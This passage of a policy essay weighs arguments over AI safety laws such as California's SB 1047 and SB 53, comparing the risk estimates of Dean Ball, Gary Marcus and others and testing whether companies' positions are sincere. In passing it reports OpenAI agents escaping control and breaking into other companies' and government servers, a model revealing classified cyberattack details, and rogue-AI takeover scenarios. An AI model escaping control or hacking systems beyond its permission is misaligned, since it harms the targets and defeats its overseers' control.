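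Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI" that would make companies prove their systems safe before release. Ball doesn't think the government could run one very well. He pointed out that aviation regulators check that a plane's parts, such as its turbines, meet detailed technical standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane won't crash. Nobody has comparable standards for a general AI model. Tegmark replied that nuclear regulators set a target, a risk of meltdown below one in 10,000 years, and leave the design to the company. Setting a target would spare officials from having to design AI models themselves, but it doesn't solve Ball's problem. There is no agreed way to calculate the risk that an AI system will escape control, whereas engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown from experience with pumps and valves.

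Ball's main example of a law passed before such standards existed is the European Union's AI Act, which he described as 110 pages telling companies to "do a good job with AI". By his account, companies then asked what a good job was, and officials asked them what they thought. He expected this to continue for another five years. He said Colorado had copied parts of the Act, run into the same difficulty and repeatedly wanted to delay its law. This is a critic's summary rather than a record of enforcement, and guidance is normally published after a law has passed. Still, the example shows that passing a law early doesn't guarantee early protection, because companies can't follow duties that nobody has defined.

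American experience since 2024 is not very reassuring either. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it wanted to leave national security risks to federal bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dean Ball defended the change, arguing that the institute's real purpose was to develop technical standards. By June 2026 the centre's future was uncertain, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. An executive order on cybersecurity had set up a voluntary 30-day programme for testing models before release, but intelligence agencies mostly ran it and its details were to be secret. An agency that tests models in secret can't get help from outside researchers in finding its mistakes, as a civilian institute that publishes standards can.

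The clearest test of government speed came on Friday, 12 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce told Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that it had placed export controls on two of the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States, according to Page (2026), *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. Anthropic therefore had to switch off both models for every customer. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the White House that his staff had got Fable 5 to reveal classified information about cyberattacks.

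The government had shown that it could stop a frontier model within hours, with no new AI law, but not that it could do so carefully. Ball complained that officials had imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. He thought the reaction to Fable combined a genuine security concern with political motives and too little knowledge of frontier AI, and he noted that the official explanation kept changing. The episode weakens the claim that governments always act too late, but it supports Ball's doubts about how well they choose what to do.

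Other evidence is more favourable. Ball was the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, and eleven months after its publication he thought 30% to 40% of what he had wanted from it was done, with real progress on nuclear power, connections to the electricity grid and military use of AI. He also praised New York and Illinois for passing transparency laws similar to SB 53, though he was much less happy with Illinois's ban on AI therapy. Much of this evidence comes from Ball, who is well informed because he helped write federal policy, but isn't independent because he then went to work for a company that any regulator would oversee.

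### The fear of a state that can stop AI

Poor performance is a reason to expect little from regulation, but Ball also has a stronger fear that a government able to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI would itself be dangerous. He told Wiblin that if rogue AI were the main threat, governments would have to treat computing power like uranium, monitoring all of it and licensing large purchases. He thought this would require global government, far more surveillance than people are used to, and restrictions on what they could do with their own computers.

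A ban on superintelligence would have a related problem. Ball argued in the debate with Tegmark that researchers can't tell whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". Tegmark would give the public a say by keeping the ban until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but he would still have to explain who does the research in the meantime and who oversees them.

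Ball gave the deeper reason for his fear in *These Parchment Barriers*, about six weeks after he joined OpenAI. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and police to enforce their orders and workers to pay taxes. With autonomous weapons and income from data centres, a state might need neither group, and most people would have little to bargain with. He considers concentrated power the most serious long-run risk from AI. In October he told an audience at Harvard not to accept that machines will inevitably replace people in running society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

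Ball's p(doom) of 0.01% leaves out this fear, the danger he considers most serious. While Ball was working out what Shapira's question covered, Tegmark asked whether a "permanent 1984" would count, and Ball gave a figure only for AI systems that take over and kill people.

Wiblin objected that reducing the risk of a rogue AI need not involve such extreme powers. At a risk of 10%, he would fund research into how models work, require companies to be more transparent, and use some AI systems to monitor others. Ball agreed that all of this was worth doing. He insisted on something like the International Atomic Energy Agency only for a world in which one malicious developer could destroy everything. Wiblin suggested that well-behaved AI systems might be able to fend off such an attack if they had far more computing power. Ball thought that was possible, though he expected a rogue AI to be more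 dangerous than Wiblin did.

Whether governments should have the extreme powers depends heavily on the risk estimate. Suppose that letting governments halt AI anywhere would halve the risk of a takeover but create a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The powers would be worth having only if the risk of a takeover was above 2%. Ball's estimate is far below that and Wiblin's is far above it, so they could agree about how trustworthy governments are and still reach opposite conclusions.

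SB 1047 was far from this. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to verify some customers' identities, and in 2024 Ball cited that requirement as a sign that the bill was sweeping. A year later he told Wiblin that he expected cloud companies to make similar checks, as banks do, to keep groups like Al-Qaeda from getting large amounts of computing power. Fear of an all-powerful state is therefore a much better argument against a global ban than against SB 1047.

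Blocking safety laws also leaves the government's existing powers over AI companies in place. Earlier in 2026, the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two clashed over restrictions on military uses of its AI. Ball told Persuasion that he would have resigned over the designation if he had still been in the administration. Officials used existing powers to make that designation and to switch off Fable 5 in June. A statute that specified when the government could stop a model, how much notice it had to give and how a company could appeal might leave officials less room to abuse their power than they have now.

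## Low estimates of extinction risk with support for strong rules

Dean Ball put the risk of a deadly AI takeover at about 0.01% and had opposed SB 1047. Gary Marcus also thought extinction very unlikely, but he backed the bill and wished it were stricter.

### Gary Marcus from 2023 to 2026

At a US Senate hearing with Sam Altman in May 2023, Marcus called for a national or international agency to govern AI. Soon afterwards he told AFP that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't very concrete, according to TRENDS MENA. The Star published the same interview as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, but the claim in the text is only that the threat may "currently" be overblown.

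When Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024, Marcus wrote that the day "broke my heart". In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he regretted all the main changes, most of which Anthropic had requested. He therefore wanted a stricter law than Dario Amodei did, although Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Marcus also wrote that the state could now basically use the bill only after something terrible had happened. This overstated the damage a little, since the state could still act on an imminent risk.

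Marcus supported the weaker version of SB 1047 anyway, mainly as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor who later wrote with Ball about regulating companies instead of models, told him that accident law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. But the law can't deter people who don't know that it applies to them, and SB 1047 would have made that clear. Marcus also feared that if the bill failed, people would conclude that big technology companies always win, and nobody would bother with the next one. This fear was too gloomy, at least in California, where Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. Marcus agreed with OpenAI that a patchwork of state laws could stifle AI and that federal legislation was needed, but he didn't see this as a reason to reject the state bill.

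His estimate rose in 2025. In May he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, and Shapira (2025), in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, framed the choice as a p(doom) of about 50% or less than 1%, with Marcus on the low side. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus wrote that he was "at maybe 3%". He had always thought humanity too resourceful and too widely spread for an AI to wipe it out, but he now saw a real risk that a powerful and reckless person could spread a badly controlled AI through robots and weapons. He had Musk in mind. Musk's company xAI had just released Grok 4 and was struggling to stop it from producing antisemitic remarks, and at the launch Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. A year earlier, Musk and Marcus had been on the same side over SB 1047.

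Marcus's p(doom) at least tripled in two months, but his policy demands hardly changed. In July 2025 he asked for liability, auditing, malpractice standards and international treaties, which would have fit his 2023 views just as well. He therefore probably didn't derive his policy from his p(doom).

The 3% appears to be the latest figure Marcus has given. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people needn't worry about that scenario. He thought a decade of such warnings had mainly made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each one. He also criticized the voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Nautilus' *“Morally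 Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes his summary of its first point as "We agree not to be regulated." He told PBS News in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies could not be left to regulate themselves. On 5 October he warned that AI would cost lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

### A small chance of an enormous loss

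With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an average of 80 million deaths. That is as many as if AI were certain to cause the smallest event Marcus calls a catastrophe. At Marcus's 3%, the average is 240 million.

Safety regulators in other fields set limits well below 1% a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks from work, including those from chemical plants, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally considers a hazard intolerable if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it each year. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Companies must reduce risks between these two limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

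Extinction would kill everybody, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. The next table assumes each risk is spread evenly over a century, although Marcus gave no period for his 3%.

| Extinction risk over a century | Average deaths | Yearly risk to each person | Under the British limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | On the edge of broadly acceptable |
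| 1% | 80 million | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| 3% | 240 million | 1 in 3,300 | Three times the limit |
| 10% | 800 million | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times the limit |

If Ball's 0.01% covers a century, it is at the level below which the regulator would largely stop worrying. If it covers a shorter period, it is well above that level. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within ten years is at least 100 times the limit.

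The British limits work best where somebody can calculate the risk, for instance from records of how often valves fail. Nobody has such records for extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, said that anyone who gives a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. The comparison still shows that a person who believes in a 1% risk can't dismiss it as too small to regulate. Whether a particular law is worth having depends on how much of that risk it would remove.

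### Disasters with survivors

Marcus has mainly feared that people will misuse AI. He thinks a biological weapon made at home could do a lot of damage but would come nowhere near killing everyone. In May 2023, he told CTech (2023) that he expected stock market crashes, and deaths among people who took the wrong medicine because of false medical information.

Others make the same distinction. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, published after Coxon's resignation, expresses doubt that a godlike computer will destroy humanity, but predicts "crisis risks" such as mass hacking of websites that run on old code. It concludes that these call for "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers". Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* calls talk of extinction a distraction from the many lesser disasters that deserve attention, and says AI clearly needs oversight.

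This reasoning fits SB 1047 well, since the bill's definition of critical harm started at $500 million of damage. Aaronson stressed that people could support the bill without being "doomers" like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone.

However, a more likely disaster doesn't necessarily cause more expected deaths. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that kills 80 million people, and a separate 3% chance of extinction, which would kill about 8 billion. The expected death toll is 16 million from the disaster and 240 million from extinction. If a law cut both risks by the same proportion, about 94% of the lives it saved would come from preventing extinction. The smaller disaster would be the stronger reason for the law only if the law cut that risk by a proportion more than 15 times as large.

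That may well be true of a bill like SB 1047. Testers can check whether a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, and a company can then fix the model or withhold it. They would have far more trouble testing a system that was much more intelligent than them and tried to deceive them. Marcus's definition of catastrophe also includes disasters that kill far more than 1% of people, so his average would be higher than 16 million.

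### Harms that are already happening

Some of the best-known critics of extinction talk want strict rules because of present harms rather than future disasters. In March 2023, after Musk and others signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender published a reply with two colleagues, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. (*Stochastic Parrots* was their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.) They rejected the letter's fear of powerful digital minds as imaginary and pointed to what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data, ensure people know when they are looking at synthetic media, and hold companies accountable for what their products produce.

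Those rules are demanding, but they differ from the ones in SB 1047. A developer could disclose all its training data and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon, and weapons tests would not show whether a model was trained on stolen books.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, makes a case for enforcement that doesn't require a risk estimate. She argued in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026) that laws against deceptive practices, hacking and defective products already apply to AI companies, although people talk as though no laws did. She wanted officials to investigate the recent cases in which AI systems hacked companies and government servers. Some of the laws involved carry criminal penalties.

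Concern about present harms can also lead people to oppose a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Zoe Lofgren, the congresswoman OpenAI had cited on the risk of companies leaving California, complained in a letter to Wiener that SB 1047 was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Marcus quoted this passage with approval, though he supported the bill and found the rest of her letter problematic. He thought the bill too narrow and worried that if it passed, legislators would be tempted to say, "Great, AI has been taken care of".

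Lofgren and Marcus were right that SB 1047 was narrow. It would have done almost nothing for the victim of a deepfake or a job applicant rejected by a biased system. It is harder to tell whether passing it would have made laws on those subjects less likely. Wiener replied that it was one of many AI bills before the legislature, and that he had supported several of the others, including some on deepfakes. This shows that legislators could work on both kinds of law at once, but it doesn't rule out the complacency that Marcus feared.

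Some people supported SB 1047 even though it barely addressed their concerns. Mark Lemley, a Stanford technology law professor, noted that Hollywood had joined the campaign for a bill that had "essentially nothing to do with things they care about". He attributed this to frustration with generative AI and a wish to regulate it in any way possible. The campaigners' account, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, also mentions allies whose specific concerns were only distantly related to the bill, though it adds that a later open letter from show business showed more interest in existential risk. Endorsing SB 1047 is therefore poor evidence of a high p(doom).

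### Making companies prove that their products are safe

A *precautionary rule* restricts or burdens an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm. Supporters often defend such rules as fair, arguing that a company that exposes the public to a new technology should have to show that it is safe. TheWrap's *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* quotes the analyst Dilip Sarangan asking, "When did society become a testing environment?" Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told the New York Times that companies would make the necessary investments if they understood that their products "have to be safe before they can advance". Talking Points Memo, which repeats his remark, compares the current situation to a Manhattan Project in which private firms compete for a trillion-dollar prize to build the first nuclear bomb, with no safety rules and no government access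 to their work.

The burden of proof matters most when there isn't enough evidence either way. Suppose nobody can show whether a new model is dangerous. Under ordinary accident law, the company may release it, and people it injures have to prove fault afterwards. Under the "FDA for AI" that Max Tegmark wants, the company would have to wait until it could show the model was safe. Two people with very different risk estimates could agree that the company should bear the burden of proof.

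But they would also have to agree on how much proof is enough. No company can prove that a risk is zero, so officials would need to choose a maximum, which brings back the argument about probabilities. The company would then need a way to measure the risk, and Ball complains that nobody has one. People who disagree about the odds can therefore support a rule that shifts the burden of proof, but they can't write its details without settling that disagreement.

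SB 1047 did not go as far as Tegmark's proposal. Under its original "reasonable assurance" standard, developers would have had to provide something closer to proof. After the bill was amended in August 2024, the state would have had to show in court that a developer had failed to take reasonable care.

### What precaution can cost

Delaying a useful technology also does harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047, argued in an essay on its website that developing AI is "a moral obligation". It dismissed fears of AI as another moral panic, like earlier ones about electric lighting and radio. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the broader argument that precautions carry risks of their own, so a principle that forbade every risky step would forbid the precautions too.

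The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay and on the risk estimate. Suppose that advanced AI could prevent 1% of the world's roughly 170,000 daily deaths. A year's delay would then lead to about 620,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. The next table shows how much of the extinction risk a rule would have to remove to save as many lives, on average, as are lost to the delay.

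| Extinction risk | Share to remove, one-month delay | Share to remove, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 6% | 78% |

Even a weak rule could make up for a year's delay if Marcus's estimate is right, but if Ball's is right, almost no rule could unless it also prevented smaller disasters. SB 1047 set no waiting period for models that passed their tests, so it would probably have caused a delay of much less than a year. The objection is more serious for long bans and for rules that keep a drug-discovery tool off the market because of dangers it doesn't pose.

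Another objection is that if a loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can seem to justify any rule. For example, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people. If the tolerable frequency fell in the same proportion, the highest tolerable extinction risk over a century would be about 1 in 8 billion, and no AI company could show that it met that standard.

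Counting only people alive today limits how extreme the conclusions can get. If the extinction risk were one in a billion and a rule removed a tenth of it, the rule would save 0.8 of a life on average, worth $5.6 million at the $7 million a life that Shulman and Thornley used. Few laws cost that little. Including 10^16 future people (10 million billion) would raise the average to a million lives saved, which could justify almost any expense. So the objection works against someone who counts vast numbers of future people and is willing to act on minute probabilities, but not against someone who, like Marcus, puts the risk at 3%.

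### People who doubted both extinction and the bill

Lemley shared much of Marcus's scepticism about AI but not his enthusiasm for SB 1047. In a September 2024 Stanford Law School interview, *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated". He thought most people who worried about it were confusing AI's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He accepted that some AI projects, such as autonomous weapons, posed real risks. Like Marcus, he wanted national rules, though he thought Congress was unlikely to pass any. On SB 1047 he concluded, "I'm just not sure the benefits are worth the costs".

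Lemley and Marcus differed mainly about those costs. Lemley expected startups to find compliance much harder than Google would, and he thought the bill would still significantly burden open-source developers after the amendments. Some of his concern came from reading the bill too broadly. He said it would make companies evaluate all their AI projects, and thought applying its safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry would be overkill. The bill would have exempted such an AI unless it cost as much to train as a frontier model. His worry about open-source developers is better founded, because they can't track what other people do with their code.

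The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later asked to help design different rules, objected that no developer can predict every possible use of a model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), she also thought SB 1047 would stifle innovation. Marcus answered in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that her description didn't match what the bill called for and that she offered little as an alternative. They disagreed about what the bill would do, so neither needed to mention p(doom).

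One reader of Marcus's essay on SB 1047 thought AI was too weak for the bill to make sense. The reader called it "a gift to the industry", arguing that language models "can't do anything but model language" and that a law treating them as potential weapons would officially endorse the industry's marketing. Marcus made a similar complaint in 2026 about people who predict extinction, but he had thought the bill would restrain companies more than it would help their marketing. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies two years after the reader's comment, which undercuts the reader's premise.

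### Distrust of companies and distrust of regulators

Ball expects a regulator to drift away from its purpose, while Marcus expects companies to neglect safety unless the law forces them to take it seriously. In his essay on SB 1047, Marcus recalled that Altman had told the Senate he strongly favoured regulation, and that OpenAI was at the same time working privately to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on letting lawyers "clean up the mess" afterwards.

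The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence will never arrive, and this makes him trust AI companies less. His *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* argues that recent accidents were side effects of reckless experiments in pursuit of an imaginary goal. He would prefer the labs to follow ordinary safety procedures and concentrate on useful products, but he advocates intervention because they "seem incapable of such reforms". He finally decided to support regulation after hearing Anthropic employees imply that they would risk a disaster to achieve their vision, though he still does not think the danger of AI killing everyone is real.

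Ball mostly cites slow or clumsy government, and Marcus mostly cites companies breaking their word. This evidence doesn't show that companies would behave well if left alone or that a regulator would do better. Events in 2026 gave both men new examples. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the government also forced Anthropic to switch off two models without clearly explaining why. Marcus had hoped that SB 1047 would settle part of the argument by showing that innovation could continue under a safety law. Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 is too light to provide the same test.

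Khan distrusts both the companies and the officials who now oversee them. She called the White House accord "laughably toothless". She also doubted that the FTC, which had just confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, would seriously pursue chief executives who have private lunches with the president. She trusts the laws themselves, which state officials can also enforce. When her interviewer asked whether lawsuits would take too long, she admitted they could, but pointed out that Florida's attorney general was already going to court.

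## Sincere belief or self-interest: how the explanations can be tested

People who distrust AI companies usually question their motives. When a company opposes a safety law, critics suspect that it doesn't believe its own arguments, or believes them only because they're profitable. These suspicions can be tested if self-interest would lead to different behavior than sincere belief would. For example, someone who opposes a state bill because they expect Congress to act should reconsider if Congress does nothing, but not merely because they change jobs.

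| Rival explanation | What it predicts that a sincere mediating belief doesn't |
|---|---|
| Money or status | The position shifts when the person's job, shares or colleagues change, even if the evidence stays the same |
| Motivated reasoning | The conclusion survives after its stated reason has gone, and a new reason appears |
| Estimates stated for effect | The person gives different figures in public and in private |
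| Differences between a company and its people | Staff who can speak freely disagree with the official position |

Motivated reasoning is the hardest explanation to detect because the person isn't lying. Someone who would lose money from a law may judge the arguments for it more harshly than those against it, and so come to sincerely believe that the law is a bad idea.

People could distort their estimates in either direction. Gary Marcus thinks warnings of extinction help AI companies raise money. But Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic, wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Outsiders can't check what he heard. Surveys that promise anonymity are a better guide, since respondents can't use their answers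 to attract investors. Researchers in the latest large survey gave an average estimate of about 18%, so the 10–20% that Geoffrey Hinton states in public is not unusual.

The SMARTmania news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published in Czech, describes how differently people inside the labs respond to similar fears. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and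 safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews can't show how common each view is.

People who think their lab does harm are more likely to leave it. Those who stay will mostly think it does good, even if nobody has changed their mind because of their salary. A difference of opinion between lab employees and outsiders is therefore weak evidence of bias. What people believed before they had a stake is more useful evidence. Sam Altman was already calling AI almost impossible to stop before OpenAI existed. This counts against the idea that he invented the argument to defend his company, although he already wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first.

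### Does the objector name a change and accept it?

Anthropic largely passed this test on SB 1047, since it judged the bill more favourably once lawmakers made most of the changes it requested. Dean Ball also passed by supporting SB 53, which contained measures he had suggested after the veto. The California Chamber of Commerce did worse, because it called AI safety regulation critical but opposed even SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it further.

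OpenAI's main request was for federal rules, which California's legislature could not provide. The sincerity of that request can be properly tested only if Congress considers a bill with similar duties.

Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it, because a self-interested company may also have terms it would accept. Suppose a sincere objector would name an acceptable change and stand by it 80% of the time, and a self-interested one would do so 50% of the time. If both explanations seemed equally likely at first, a pass raises the chance of sincerity to 62%, while a failure lowers it to 29%.

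The content of a company's requests can provide more evidence of its motives. Some of Anthropic's requests, such as more time to report incidents, would have saved it trouble. But it also asked for penalties for lying about a safety plan, and these went further than the penalties in the final bill. A company that cared only about its own costs would have had little reason to ask for them.

### Does the principle hold when it costs the company nothing?

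Critics applied this test when OpenAI backed AB 3211, the California bill on labelling AI content, but the company had already said that states could regulate deepfakes. More generally, companies rarely spend effort on bills that don't affect them, so their silence about a bill that violates their principles could reflect either sincere belief or self-interest.

Cases where a principle conflicts with the interests of the person who holds it are more informative. For example, Ball criticised how officials had imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, although he was about to join OpenAI, a competitor that could have gained customers from the controls. His fear of arbitrary state power therefore didn't depend on who was harmed by it.

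Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 is harder to interpret. The bill could have applied to xAI, which suggests he was sincere, but it would also have applied to OpenAI, a rival he had sued. His earlier calls for regulation are better evidence of sincerity, since he made them years before he founded xAI.

### Does the position follow evidence or commercial interest?

A company's evidence about risk and its commercial interests often change at the same time. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules in September 2026 is consistent with both sincere belief and self-interest. Its agents' break-ins had given it a safety reason to want the rules, and the cost of pausing while its competitors continued had given it a commercial one.

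OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence that it responds to danger, because it lost time against its competitors by pausing. The pauses aren't conclusive, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and much harsher regulation.

In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which is what one would expect if its motives were commercial. Competition had grown, but the company's models had not become less dangerous, and when it made the promise, rivals could already have carried on without it. The change fits a sincere belief only if Anthropic had come to think that its rivals were more dangerous or less likely to follow its example.

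Ball changed his view of AI regulation after trying OpenAI's o1, almost two years before he joined the company, so his job there can't easily explain that change. The job could have influenced his more urgent warnings in September 2026, but by then he also had new evidence from OpenAI's agents.

### What companies and investors spend on politics

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta reported more than $26 million, but its total also covers subjects other than AI, such as privacy and children's safety.

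Election money has gone to rival political committees. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a new network called Leading the Future had more than $100 million in commitments, with backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network includes a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future advocates a national framework in place of differing state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Meta set up separate committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

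In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and candidates who favour them. Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, lead the group.

These sums show that the donors care about the outcome, which both sincere belief and self-interest predict. Anthropic paid to promote rules that would bind it, but it also markets itself as the careful company and could gain if the law made its rivals more careful. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is evidence about him rather than about OpenAI's official policy. The donors' choice of candidates could reveal more about their motives. Donors who sincerely want strong federal rules would be expected to support candidates who would vote for those rules, and not only candidates who oppose state laws.

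### Do people without a stake reach the same view?

Some people who share AI developers' fears but don't work for a lab reach a much stricter conclusion. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about one half. According to SMARTmania, he thinks companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. Olle Häggström, who also works outside the labs, wants development to stop. But the views of a few prominent people don't show what most people with high risk estimates think.

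The best evidence on a larger group comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published in 2022 at one of six leading conferences or journals, and about 15% of those contacted took part. The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of several questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

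| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the first. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of that size, so naming the cause probably made extinction seem more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. A person's stated estimate can therefore change even when the evidence and their interests stay the same.

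When the researchers were asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that about 10% of the researchers contacted responded and that the analysis covered 1,580 people. On the first question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. On speed, 34% favored slower, 29% the current speed and 34% faster. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

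These researchers disagree widely about the risk. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. One of his readers pointed out that some low estimates probably assume that governments will restrict AI. If so, it would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason not to restrict it.

AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less. The survey is therefore a poor guide to opinion inside those companies, but a better guide to the views of people without a direct stake. It is also dated, because the researchers answered well before the incidents of 2026.

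### How many people hold a mismatched pair of views?

In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and 63% preferred the current speed or faster. The reported figures don't show how many held both views, but because the two percentages add up to 114%, at least 14% must have, assuming the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample. That is more than a quarter of those who gave a risk of 10% or more.

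In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. If it kept that wording, these researchers couldn't have rejected a slowdown on the grounds that a rival or China would carry on. They may instead have expected large benefits, or thought that safety research needs more capable models. Most of them probably don't own shares in a frontier lab, though some may hope to work for one, so money is unlikely to explain all of these mismatches.

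The public shows a similar pattern. In a September 2026 Politico poll of about 2,100 American adults, 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. Only 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI, so at least 15% saw the risk but didn't support a pause. The 63% includes 26% who called the risk "moderate", which could mean almost any probability.

A smaller survey asked researchers about both subjects after the events of summer 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems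 and catastrophic risk*, appears to describe the same survey but reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development.

Interviews can reveal some of the beliefs that these surveys miss. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from labs and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but some participants explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than lab researchers. This difference does not support the self-interest explanation, which could account for it as hype but could equally have accounted for the opposite result as an attempt to avoid regulation.

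### Which beliefs go together

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured some mediating beliefs directly. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a 1-to-5 scale and said when, if ever, people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

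In Field's results, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary says 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone can reasonably think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

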